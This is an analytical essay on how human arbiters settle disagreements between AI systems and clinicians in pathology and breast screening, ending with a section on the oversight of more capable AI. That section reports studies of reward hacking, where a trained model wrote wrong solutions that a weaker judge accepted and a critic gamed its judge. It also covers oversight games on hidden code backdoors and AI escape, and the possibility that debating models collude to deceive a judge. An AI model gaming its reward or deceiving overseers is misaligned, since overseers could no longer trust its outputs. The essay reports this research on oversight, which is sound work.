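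Sandbank and colleagues report that "several" cancer diagnoses changed but give no total, so readers cannot calculate how many alerts were right. They describe four cases. In two, pathologists had reported in-situ cancer with suspected or very limited invasion, and the alert led them to diagnose a larger invasive cancer. In the other two, the diagnosis changed from benign to atypical ductal hyperplasia. The 272 alerts were meant to catch invasive cancers that had been diagnosed as benign, but none of the four cases was of this kind.

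The AI's sensitivity for invasive cancer during this period was 98 percent, but the researchers treated the pathologists' final reports as correct. The AI's verdict would therefore count as correct if it and the pathologist both missed a cancer, and as a false alarm if it found a cancer that the pathologist wrongly dismissed. Ibex Medical Analytics, which makes the AI, employed several of the researchers.

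A newer study from Wales, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), used another Ibex product on 848 stomach biopsy cases after pathologists had reported them. The study found eight missed lesions and 39 false alerts. Seven of the eight were intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. A cytokeratin stain confirmed that the other was a cancer, which a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer. The AI also flagged all 40 malignant cases in the study, but experts re-examined only cases in which the AI and the original report disagreed, so they would not have found a cancer that both had missed.

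The most careful study of this kind is Articulate Pro, which tested Paige Prostate in English hospitals. In its second-read phase, which covered 386 cases at two hospitals, pathologists had to lock their report before they could see the AI's verdict. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting in the Articulate Pro study* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports that pathologists resolved each important disagreement by ordering a stain or asking a colleague, who could see both verdicts.

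The published counts imply that the AI flagged 24 cases that pathologists had called benign. Pathologists changed two of these diagnoses, one to a low-grade cancer and one to ASAP. They kept all 11 diagnoses of cancer or ASAP that the AI had not flagged. Nine of the 11 were ASAP, a category on which pathologists often disagree, so it is unclear whether the AI was wrong about them.

| Study | Cases or samples flagged only by the AI | Upheld | Share upheld |
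|---|---|---|---|
| da Silva and colleagues, prostate | 38 | 11 | 29% |
| Aslam and colleagues, stomach | 47 | 8 | 17% |
| Browning and colleagues, prostate | 24 | 2 | 8% |

All these rates are far higher than in breast screening, where roughly 1 percent of AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis. This doesn't mean the pathology AI is more reliable, because people who have a biopsy usually already have a symptom or an abnormal test result, and half of the Brazilian patients had cancer. The studies also counted precancerous or uncertain findings as successes.

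The cancer that Browning and colleagues' AI "found" shows how hard it can be to assign credit. The pathologist had noticed the tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing the AI would check the case next, the pathologist reported it as benign and waited to see whether the AI would flag the same spot. It did, and the stain led to a cancer diagnosis. The pathologist might well have ordered the stain without the AI.

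### When expert opinion is the answer key

Many studies settle disagreements by asking experts to look at the tissue again, without a new stain. If the experts know what the AI found, that may influence the opinion researchers then use to judge the AI.

In Perincheri and colleagues' study, the AI flagged 34 cores that pathologists had reported as free of cancer and atypical glands. Two specialists re-read the images mixed with 30 randomly chosen ones, without knowing the AI's verdict or the original diagnosis. At least one of them saw atypical glands in 16 of the 34 flagged cores, but in only 1 of the 22 randomly chosen benign cores. The AI's flags were therefore informative, since they identified cores that specialists found suspicious without being prompted.

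Two of the remaining 18 cores contained no prostate glands. For the other 16, the researchers told the specialists that the AI had flagged the image and showed them the suspicious spot. In 6 of these cases, at least one specialist then changed a benign reading to atypical, which is not a diagnosis of cancer. The paper's discussion gives the share as about half, but its counts give 38 percent.

| Reference standard | Share of the AI's flags counted as correct |
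|---|---|
| Original diagnosis | 92.9% |
| After blinded re-reading | 96.6% |
| After re-reading with the AI's marks | 97.9% |

The AI's output stayed the same throughout, apart from the removal of the two cores without glands. Its apparent false alarms fell from 34 to 10 mainly because the specialists disagreed with the original diagnosis. The first improvement is fairly convincing because the specialists were blinded. The second could be due to automation bias, or the AI's marks could have helped the specialists notice something real, since most of the flagged areas were less than 0.2 millimetres across and easy to miss. The researchers could have tested which explanation was right by also marking random spots on benign cores, or by staining the disputed tissue.

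A small comparison in *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* (2025) shows a similar shift. One pathologist had reported 19 biopsies as normal. A second pathologist called 6 of them normal using digital slides alone, but only 2 with the AI's output in view. The AI alone also classified 2 as normal. The AI would look more accurate if researchers judged it against the AI-assisted reading rather than the same pathologist's unaided reading.

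A majority vote among experts who have not seen the AI's verdict avoids this influence, but sometimes there is no majority. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues, 2023), ten pathologists graded 227 slides of prostate cancer, and at least six agreed on the grade for only 151. The AI's agreement with individual pathologists averaged 0.77 on a kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the pathologists' own averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. On the 151 slides with a consensus, the AI's score rose to 0.90.

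The higher figure describes the cases that most experts agree on. The other third of the slides had no agreed answer to mark the AI against, and a pathologist and an AI are most likely to differ on these slides. Tolkach and colleagues similarly excluded 75 slides with suspicious but inconclusive findings from their main figures for detecting cancer.

In Articulate Pro, pathologists revised 21 of the 386 reports (5.4 percent) after seeing the AI's results, and 19 of these revisions concerned the grade. Panels of specialists judged that five of the 21 could have affected the patient's care, for example by making treatment more suitable than monitoring.

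Only 9 of the 19 revised grades matched the AI's. The other 10 matched neither the AI's nor the pathologist's original grade. In two cases, the AI proposed a higher grade than the pathologist, but the final report gave a lower one. In another, the pathologist and the AI both chose grade group 4, but the final report gave 3. The AI seems to have contributed mainly by prompting a second look.

It is unclear how many of these changes depended on the AI. Pathologists disagree about grades so often that a colleague's review of randomly chosen cases would probably have changed some grades too, but Browning and colleagues did not test this. They also calculated the AI's accuracy against the final reports, which pathologists wrote after seeing the AI's results, because waiting for an expert panel would have delayed patients' results.

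### What happens when AI reduces staining

Two trials at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands tested whether AI could reduce the need for stains. Both alternated two-week periods of reading with and without AI. In the AI periods, pathologists had the AI's results from the start and recorded no separate verdict, so the trials measure how well pathologists read with AI more than how they resolve disagreements with it.

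The CONFIDENT-B trial, reported in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024), covered 190 samples of sentinel lymph nodes, the nodes that breast cancer is likely to reach first. The laboratory applied an additional stain to every sample in which the pathologist saw no cancer on the ordinary slides. This stain revealed missed cancers before the final report, whether or not the AI had flagged them. But samples that pathologists called positive did not get the stain, so the trial could not reveal false alarms from the AI that pathologists had accepted.

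| Cancer found on ordinary slides, before staining | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All metastases | 15 of 25 (60%) | 19 of 34 (56%) |
| Micrometastases (under 2 mm) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

Both differences could easily be due to chance. Pathologists needed a stain to find 40 percent of the metastases with AI and 44 percent without it. The AI periods happened to include more very small metastases, and the reduction became statistically significant, at about a third, only after the researchers adjusted for size.

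In one of the two cases where pathologists using AI missed a micrometastasis, the pathologist and the AI disagreed. The AI had outlined the tumour cells in yellow and orange, its colours for low and medium suspicion, but the pathologist passed over them. The routine stain soon showed that the AI was right. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues suspect that the pathologist never checked the outline. The AI made about ten marks per slide, and a typical sample had nine slides, so a pathologist might have to check more than 90 marks to find the tumour cells.

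*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports the CONFIDENT-P study of 237 prostate biopsy slides from 82 patients. With AI, the risk of using a stain per detected cancer was 45 percent lower when counted by patient and 59 percent lower when counted by slide. Pathologists in the control periods worked with both ordinary slides and stains, whereas those using AI ordered stains as needed and for every slide that looked negative. Some of the reduction may therefore come from not staining obvious cancers, which pathologists might also have managed without AI. Here too, staining every slide that looked negative protected patients from missed cancers.

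Articulate Pro had no such rule once pathologists could use the AI throughout their reading. The share of cases with a stain fell from 39 to 24 percent at one hospital, from 26 to 14 percent at another and from 40 to 21 percent at the third. The mix of diagnoses did not change significantly, which is reassuring, but a few missed cancers would not change the mix enough to notice.

Many of the abandoned stains were probably unnecessary. Blilie and colleagues ran a different AI on 510 slides for which pathologists had needed a stain to reach a diagnosis. At a cautious threshold, it could have avoided 21 to 44 percent of the stains, depending on the laboratory, without missing a cancer. A 2026 review, *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, also concludes that AI can reduce staining safely, but finds stronger evidence for supervised use than for general clinical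 benefit.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues want to go further and stop staining apparently negative lymph nodes unless the patient had drug treatment before surgery. They point out that the AI outlined 23 of the 24 micrometastases in their trial, and that stains are imperfect too, because even ten slices cover only about a tenth of a tissue block. But the AI's outlines help only if the pathologist notices them, and pathologists using the AI missed 2 of 10 micrometastases. The AI had outlined one of these, and the other was invisible on the ordinary slide.

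Ending routine staining would also remove the evidence that revealed these misses. If pathologists order stains only for cases that they or the AI flag as suspicious, nobody tests the cases that both classify as normal, as in breast screening. A laboratory could limit this problem cheaply by continuing to stain a random sample of those cases, as da Silva and colleagues did.

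## When a human arbiter improves on the AI, and when the arbiter makes it worse

Breast screening has no test as quick as a pathologist's stain, so programmes usually treat the human arbiter's decision as final. Whether this improves the result depends on how often the AI is right in a dispute and how well the arbiter can tell when it is.

### A model of a fallible arbiter

Suppose a reader and an AI disagree about whether a case is suspicious, so exactly one of them is right. Suppose also that an arbiter picks the right side 80 percent of the time, whether that is the reader or the AI. If the arbiter decides every dispute, 80 percent end correctly. If the AI's verdict always stands, the share that end correctly is the share in which the AI is right. Using the arbiter is therefore better only when the AI is right in fewer than 80 percent of disputes.

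When q is below 0.2, the reader who disagreed with the AI is right more than 80 percent of the time, so a programme would also make fewer errors by always siding with that reader than by using an arbiter.

Now suppose q is 0.9 and the arbiter rules against the AI. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the AI was right all the same:

P(AI right | arbiter rejects its verdict) = (q × 0.2) ÷ (q × 0.2 + (1 − q) × 0.8)

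= (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 69 percent

If the AI is right in 90 of 100 disputes (q = 0.9) and the arbiter decides four out of five disputes correctly, the arbiter wrongly rejects the AI's verdict in 18 of those 90 and correctly rejects it in 8 of the other 10. The AI was therefore right in 18 of the 26 cases where the arbiter rejected its verdict, or about 69 percent. That share is only 20 percent when q is 0.5, but 96 percent when q is 0.99.

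An average q can exaggerate the room for an arbiter. In the Stockholm trial, the AI and the radiologists disagreed on whether to flag 4,373 cases. Going by confirmed cancers, the AI was right in 57 percent of these disputes overall, but in only 1 percent of those where it alone had flagged the case and more than 99 percent of those where only radiologists had. A programme therefore needs a separate q for each kind of dispute.

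### When one error costs more than the other

For AI-only flags in breast screening, q is about 0.01. If all errors counted equally, the best policy would be to dismiss every such flag without looking at it. This would be right about 99 percent of the time but would miss every cancer that only the AI had found.

The picture changes if a missed cancer does 40 times as much harm as a false recall, the ratio used earlier to illustrate when an AI should hand a case to a human. Suppose the AI alone flags 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, and the arbiter is right 80 percent of the time about both groups:

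| Policy | False recalls | Cancers missed | Total errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall every woman | 990 | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| Recall none | 0 | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| Follow the arbiter | 198 | 2 | 200 | 278 |

The arbiter makes 20 times as many errors as a policy of dismissing everything, but does less harm. Real arbiters dismiss a much larger share of false alarms than this one does. In Stockholm, they dismissed about 96 percent of the AI's apparent false alarms.

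With these costs, recalling a woman is worthwhile if her chance of cancer is above 1 in 41, or 2.4 percent. If the AI flags a woman whose chance of cancer is 1 percent, the arbiter's verdict should decide whether she is recalled, because her chance rises to 3.9 percent if the arbiter upholds the flag and falls to 0.25 percent if the arbiter dismisses it. But if the AI's score reliably indicates a 30 percent chance of cancer, that chance is still almost 10 percent after the arbiter dismisses the flag, so the programme should recall the woman anyway. This arbiter should make the final decision only on flags with a chance of cancer between about 0.6 and 9 percent.

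### What the arbiter knows, and which mistakes the arbiter shares

Arbiters and the AI are both more accurate on some disputes than on others. In the earlier example of 100 disputes, the AI is right in 90 and both kinds of error count equally. Suppose the AI is confident in 80 of them and right in 78, but unsure in the other 20 and right in only 12. If the arbiter decides only those 20 and gets 16 right, and the AI's verdict stands in the rest, 94 disputes end correctly rather than 90.

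If the arbiter also has earlier mammograms for the same 20 cases, and seeing whether a feature has changed raises the arbiter's score to 19, the total becomes 97. A human who is less accurate than the AI overall has then cut the AI's errors from ten to three. This works only if the programme can identify the right cases in advance. The programme can easily check whether a woman has earlier images, but it is much harder to know whether an AI's stated confidence is reliable.

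An arbiter is less useful when they make the same mistakes as the AI. A harmless feature that fools the AI may fool the arbiter as well. Suppose the arbiter is still right in 80 of the 100 disputes, but now catches only 3 of the AI's 10 errors and upholds 77 of its 90 correct verdicts. The arbiter then rejects the AI's verdict 16 times and is wrong in 13 of them, or 81 percent, up from 69 percent. When the arbiter sides with the AI, the AI is right 92 percent of the time, down from 97 percent.

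In breast screening, arbiters probably share more mistakes with the human reader than with the AI, so an arbiter who rejects an AI-only flag may just be repeating the reader's opinion. In London, the arbiters' verdicts hardly changed the odds that an AI flag pointed to a later cancer.

### Weighing the verdict instead of obeying it

An arbiter who is right less often than the AI and has no better information can still improve the result if a rejection leads to another check. In the original example, the odds that the AI is right start at 9 to 1. The arbiter rejects wrong verdicts four times as often as right ones, so a rejection divides the odds by 4. At 2.25 to 1, the AI is still more likely to be right than wrong. If a second arbiter, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, also rejects the verdict, the odds fall to 0.56 to 1, and the programme should overrule the AI.

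A decisive test helps more. If a laboratory tested only the 26 cases in which the arbiter rejected the AI's verdict, it would correct 8 of the AI's 10 errors. Testing 26 randomly chosen disputes would correct only two or three. The arbiter's verdict is therefore very useful for choosing which disputes to test, even though it is too unreliable to settle them.

| Rule for 100 disputes, with the AI right in 90 | Disputes settled correctly |
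|---|---|
| The arbiter's verdict is final | 80 |
| The AI's verdict always stands | 90 |
| Two independent arbiters must both reject the AI's verdict | 93 |
| The arbiter decides only the 20 disputes in which the AI is unsure | 94 |
| A decisive test follows whenever the arbiter rejects the AI's verdict | 98 |

Two arbiters trained in the same hospital will not make fully independent mistakes, so 93 is optimistic. The last row describes something close to ordinary practice in pathology. In screening, the nearest equivalent is a recall or an early repeat mammogram.

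### Experiments on people who have the last word

The model predicts that a human who makes the final decision will improve on a weaker AI and do worse than a stronger one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems.

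The review expressed differences in units of standard deviation to compare tasks scored in different ways. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

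| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Each hotel review is either real or fake, so if the person and the AI make independent errors, they disagree on 48 percent of reviews, and the AI is right in about 69 percent of those disputes. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, their overall accuracy of 69 percent means they settled only about 60 percent of disputes correctly. That is better than a coin toss, but they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the AI's answer in every dispute. With the birds, independent errors would leave at least one of the two right 95 percent of the time, and people's final accuracy came fairly close to that limit.

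Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That fits both examples, but the review did not test it directly. The review's benchmark is also slightly too demanding, because whichever scored higher in an experiment, the person or the AI, probably had some luck. In these experiments, the same person usually read the case and judged the disagreement with the AI, whereas an arbiter in screening is often someone who has not already committed to a verdict.

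The problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI also measured the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people made the AI's results worse.

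In the 2024 review, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI that explained itself, but this gain is relative to people working alone, not to the AI working alone. Results were better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also differ in other ways. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

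### How radiologists combine an AI's estimate with their own

To look more closely at what goes wrong, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's probability for each disease, sometimes the patient's clinical history, sometimes both and sometimes neither, in random order. Some read the same patient's X-rays with and without AI, usually at least two weeks apart. Five chest specialists, who had the clinical history but not the AI's output, supplied the reference diagnoses.

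The AI was given only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85. A formula that weighed its estimate together with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Some of that information was clinical history, which brought their estimates 4 percent closer to the reference diagnoses.

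Radiologists moved towards the AI's estimate when they saw it, but they did not improve on average. With the AI's estimate, they did better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and worse when it was unsure. They also did worse with AI when they would have been confident on their own that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their opinions:

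log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Someone who weighed both sources correctly would have b and d equal to 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 4 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.4.

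Giving the AI too little weight wastes useful information, but it can't by itself explain why radiologists got worse. In the best-fitting model, they also mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist has already counted a shadow as evidence of disease, and the AI then puts the chance of disease at 30 percent. That could be a reason to worry less, because the AI might have given a much higher figure for a truly diseased lung. A radiologist who treats the estimate as independent would instead worry more if 30 percent is above the usual rate. When the AI's estimate was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, while the correct calculation would have lowered them.

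Arbiters usually see the AI's marks and the same images the AI used, so asking them to weigh the AI's opinion in their heads makes both mistakes more likely. The alternative is to record their verdict before they see the AI's and combine the two with a formula, as in the 0.88 benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues leave open how people would respond to such a system. A radiologist who knows that a formula will discount their opinion might exaggerate it.

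Because radiologists were bad at combining the AI's estimate with their own judgement, the researchers calculated that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. If radiologists learned to combine the two correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI. Results also varied widely between radiologists, and 48 percent of them did improve with AI. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, experience did not predict who would benefit, but a realistic view of one's own accuracy did. A programme that picks its arbiters by seniority may therefore be using the wrong criterion.

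One weakness is that the reference diagnoses are expert opinions rather than confirmed disease, though several other ways of constructing them gave similar results. The AI was also an academic system from 2019. A more accurate one would be right in more disputes, so the habit of underweighting it would cause more errors.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) develops the same idea into a general theory. It defines the benefit of AI help as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for misusing it. Depending on the balance, the best performer may be the person alone, the AI alone or the person with AI. One proposed remedy is to train the AI on what people's own information doesn't explain, so that its advice overlaps less with what they already know, which could make it a better adviser even if it is no more accurate.

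### When the AI is far ahead

On some medical tasks, the AI's lead is now much larger than in the chest X-ray study. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system solved 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians solved 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

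Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which the AI's lead was smaller. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of emergency cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians.

None of these figures comes from arbitration, but they give a rough idea of q. If the AI and the physician make independent errors, the share of disputes in which the AI is right, counting only those where one of the two is right, would be:

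| Cases | AI | Physicians | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, Microsoft | 83% | 36% | 90% |
| Emergency cases, Microsoft | 80% | 47% | 82% |
| Emergency cases, OpenAI model | 67% | 55% | 62% |

An arbiter who is right in 80 percent of disputes would clearly improve on the OpenAI model, make little difference on Microsoft's emergency cases and make results worse on the very hard ones. Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't the main reason for the result on the hard cases. Even if physicians had solved every case the AI got wrong, the AI would still have been right in 79 percent of the disputes. If the two tended to fail on the same cases, that share would be above 90 percent.

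Nobody has measured how well a physician would arbitrate such disputes. A physician who solves 36 percent of the cases unaided might do much better when choosing between two proposed diagnoses, because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. The arbiter could also order a test to distinguish between them. But a persuasive wrong diagnosis could mislead the arbiter. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, and a panel of specialists might do better than they did.

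Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The comparison should produce a record of real disagreements. If the researchers also follow patients long enough to learn the correct diagnoses, they could measure q directly.

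## What carries over to the oversight of more capable AI systems

In breast screening, human readers and the AI perform about equally well. Researchers who work on scalable oversight worry about tasks where the AI is clearly better, such as writing a program that its human checkers could not have written and may struggle to follow. Developers also train AI models on people's verdicts, so if people approve convincing mistakes, the model learns to make more of them.

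Most proposals for overseeing more capable AI systems use AI to help people with the checking. People can rate only the cases an AI is unsure about, judge a debate between two AI systems, or read one AI's criticism of another's work.

### Sending people the cases on which the AI is unsure

In the Dutch hybrid procedure, radiologists read only the mammograms the AI was uncertain about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same idea in fact-checking at Google DeepMind. An AI checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. The verdict stood if confidence was above 62 percent; otherwise, human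 raters decided by majority vote.

Giving people some of the sentences improved accuracy even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. The AI alone was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on only 60.5 percent. Giving people those sentences replaced about 111 AI errors with about 80 human ones, which reduced total errors from about 236 to 206 and raised accuracy to 89.3 percent.

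The researchers then showed raters parts of the AI's output. Showing only the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked best. This raised the average rater's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on sentences the AI had got wrong (64.0 percent, against 61.5 without help). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 85 percent, but significantly worse when it was wrong. When raters saw only the search results and quotations, the combined procedure reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

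Some of that last gain probably came from practice, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combined procedure reached 90.3 percent accuracy with more experienced raters who had no help. Showing these raters the evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which slightly inflates the result.

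### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two copies of an AI model defend opposite answers to a question and can attack each other's claims. A judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so the side arguing for the truth would usually win. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a judge could decide correctly after inspecting only a small part of the transcript.

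Early experiments with debate had mixed results, according to a review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, debate worked better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently help. Ordinary use of AI is closer to consultancy, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

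Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system chess players use:

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) ÷ 400))

A player who is 400 points behind should win 1 game in 11, or about 9 percent. But skill at a particular game can differ from general ability, so some games favour the overseer more than others. The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

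| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden enemy in a group) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated wargame | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for oversight in steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each have an 80 percent chance of success would all succeed only 51 percent of the time.

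Debate's lead is smaller than it looks, because a judge choosing at random between the two sides would be right half the time. The test also assumed that both debaters would try to win, whereas two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, and greater capability did not help debaters defeat them. In all four games, success rates fell further against stronger systems.

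Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When judges had a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

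The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made sure that about half held a mistaken belief about the topic. Some of the improvement could be judges returning to chance level. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too small to show that a final score of 57.6 percent is better than guessing. Combining the votes of several judges gave a score of 62.5 percent, or 65.3 percent when confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion among the judges after the debate brought no further improvement.

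Reading the debates helped AI judges less reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as judge and never using the correct answers. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions and received a reward of 1 − r as the critic.

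Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a problem known as reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and stayed near its peak. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. Staying near the peak matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every exchange by writing very long criticisms, and the researchers had to limit them to 150 words.

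### What a single criticism can do

A judge may need only the critic's opening statement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that further rebuttals made no measurable difference on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

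In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once the judges in these pairings had a criticism to read, they also did less of their own checking and treated its claims as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but testing a critic and a judge separately before relying on them together would take little effort.

Earlier work had shown that adding people to a strong AI critic doesn't always improve on the AI alone. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2024 to find mistakes in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

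In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) added more layers of criticism, on the theory that a criticism is easier to assess than the work it criticises. Working alone, their human participants answered 43.8 percent of hard school mathematics questions correctly. This rose to 68.8 percent when they saw two attempts by an AI that was right 63.3 percent of the time, and to 70.3 percent when they also saw AI criticisms of those attempts. Another layer of criticism lowered it to 65.6 percent. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from seeing the AI's attempts. The percentages fit a test of 64 questions, which would mean that the first layer of criticism gained one correct answer and the next lost three.

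AI criticism is already part of everyday programming. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI system that was reviewing more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. Programmers changed their code after 53 percent of its comments on human-written code and 46 percent of its comments on AI-written code. These figures resemble the share of flags that arbiters uphold. They don't directly measure how often the comments were right, because a programmer can act on a wrong comment or dismiss a right one.

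### Seven lessons from screening

Overseers should record the human verdict before showing the AI's. In MASAI, the radiologists had already seen the AI's score, so it was impossible to tell who was right in individual disagreements. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by asking judges for an answer before the debate. Jain and colleagues could tell that people were better than the AI on its least confident cases only because people had first rated those cases alone.

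It is just as important to count errors in both directions. In London, a count of false alarms alone would have hidden what arbitration cost in early detection. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both kinds of error when people judged an AI's answers to difficult science problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and the published accuracy figures imply the following:

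| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and the AI's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Showing people the AI's reasoning led them to accept the most right answers, so it would seem the best choice if that were the only measure. Showing arguments for and against gave the same overall accuracy but led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. When Jain and colleagues also showed raters opposing arguments, the raters did no better than without help.

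An overseer could estimate how many dismissed flags were right by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them. Nobody knows this number for the Stockholm trial. If 4 of 100 sampled flags turn out to be right, the best estimate for 1,000 dismissals is 40 missed problems, with a plausible range of about 10 to 100. Reviewers should not choose the sample, since they would tend to pick the cases they already doubted. The evidence on OpenAI's code reviewer has the same gap, because Trębacz and colleagues tested it on problems that people had already identified, which could not show whether its new findings were right.

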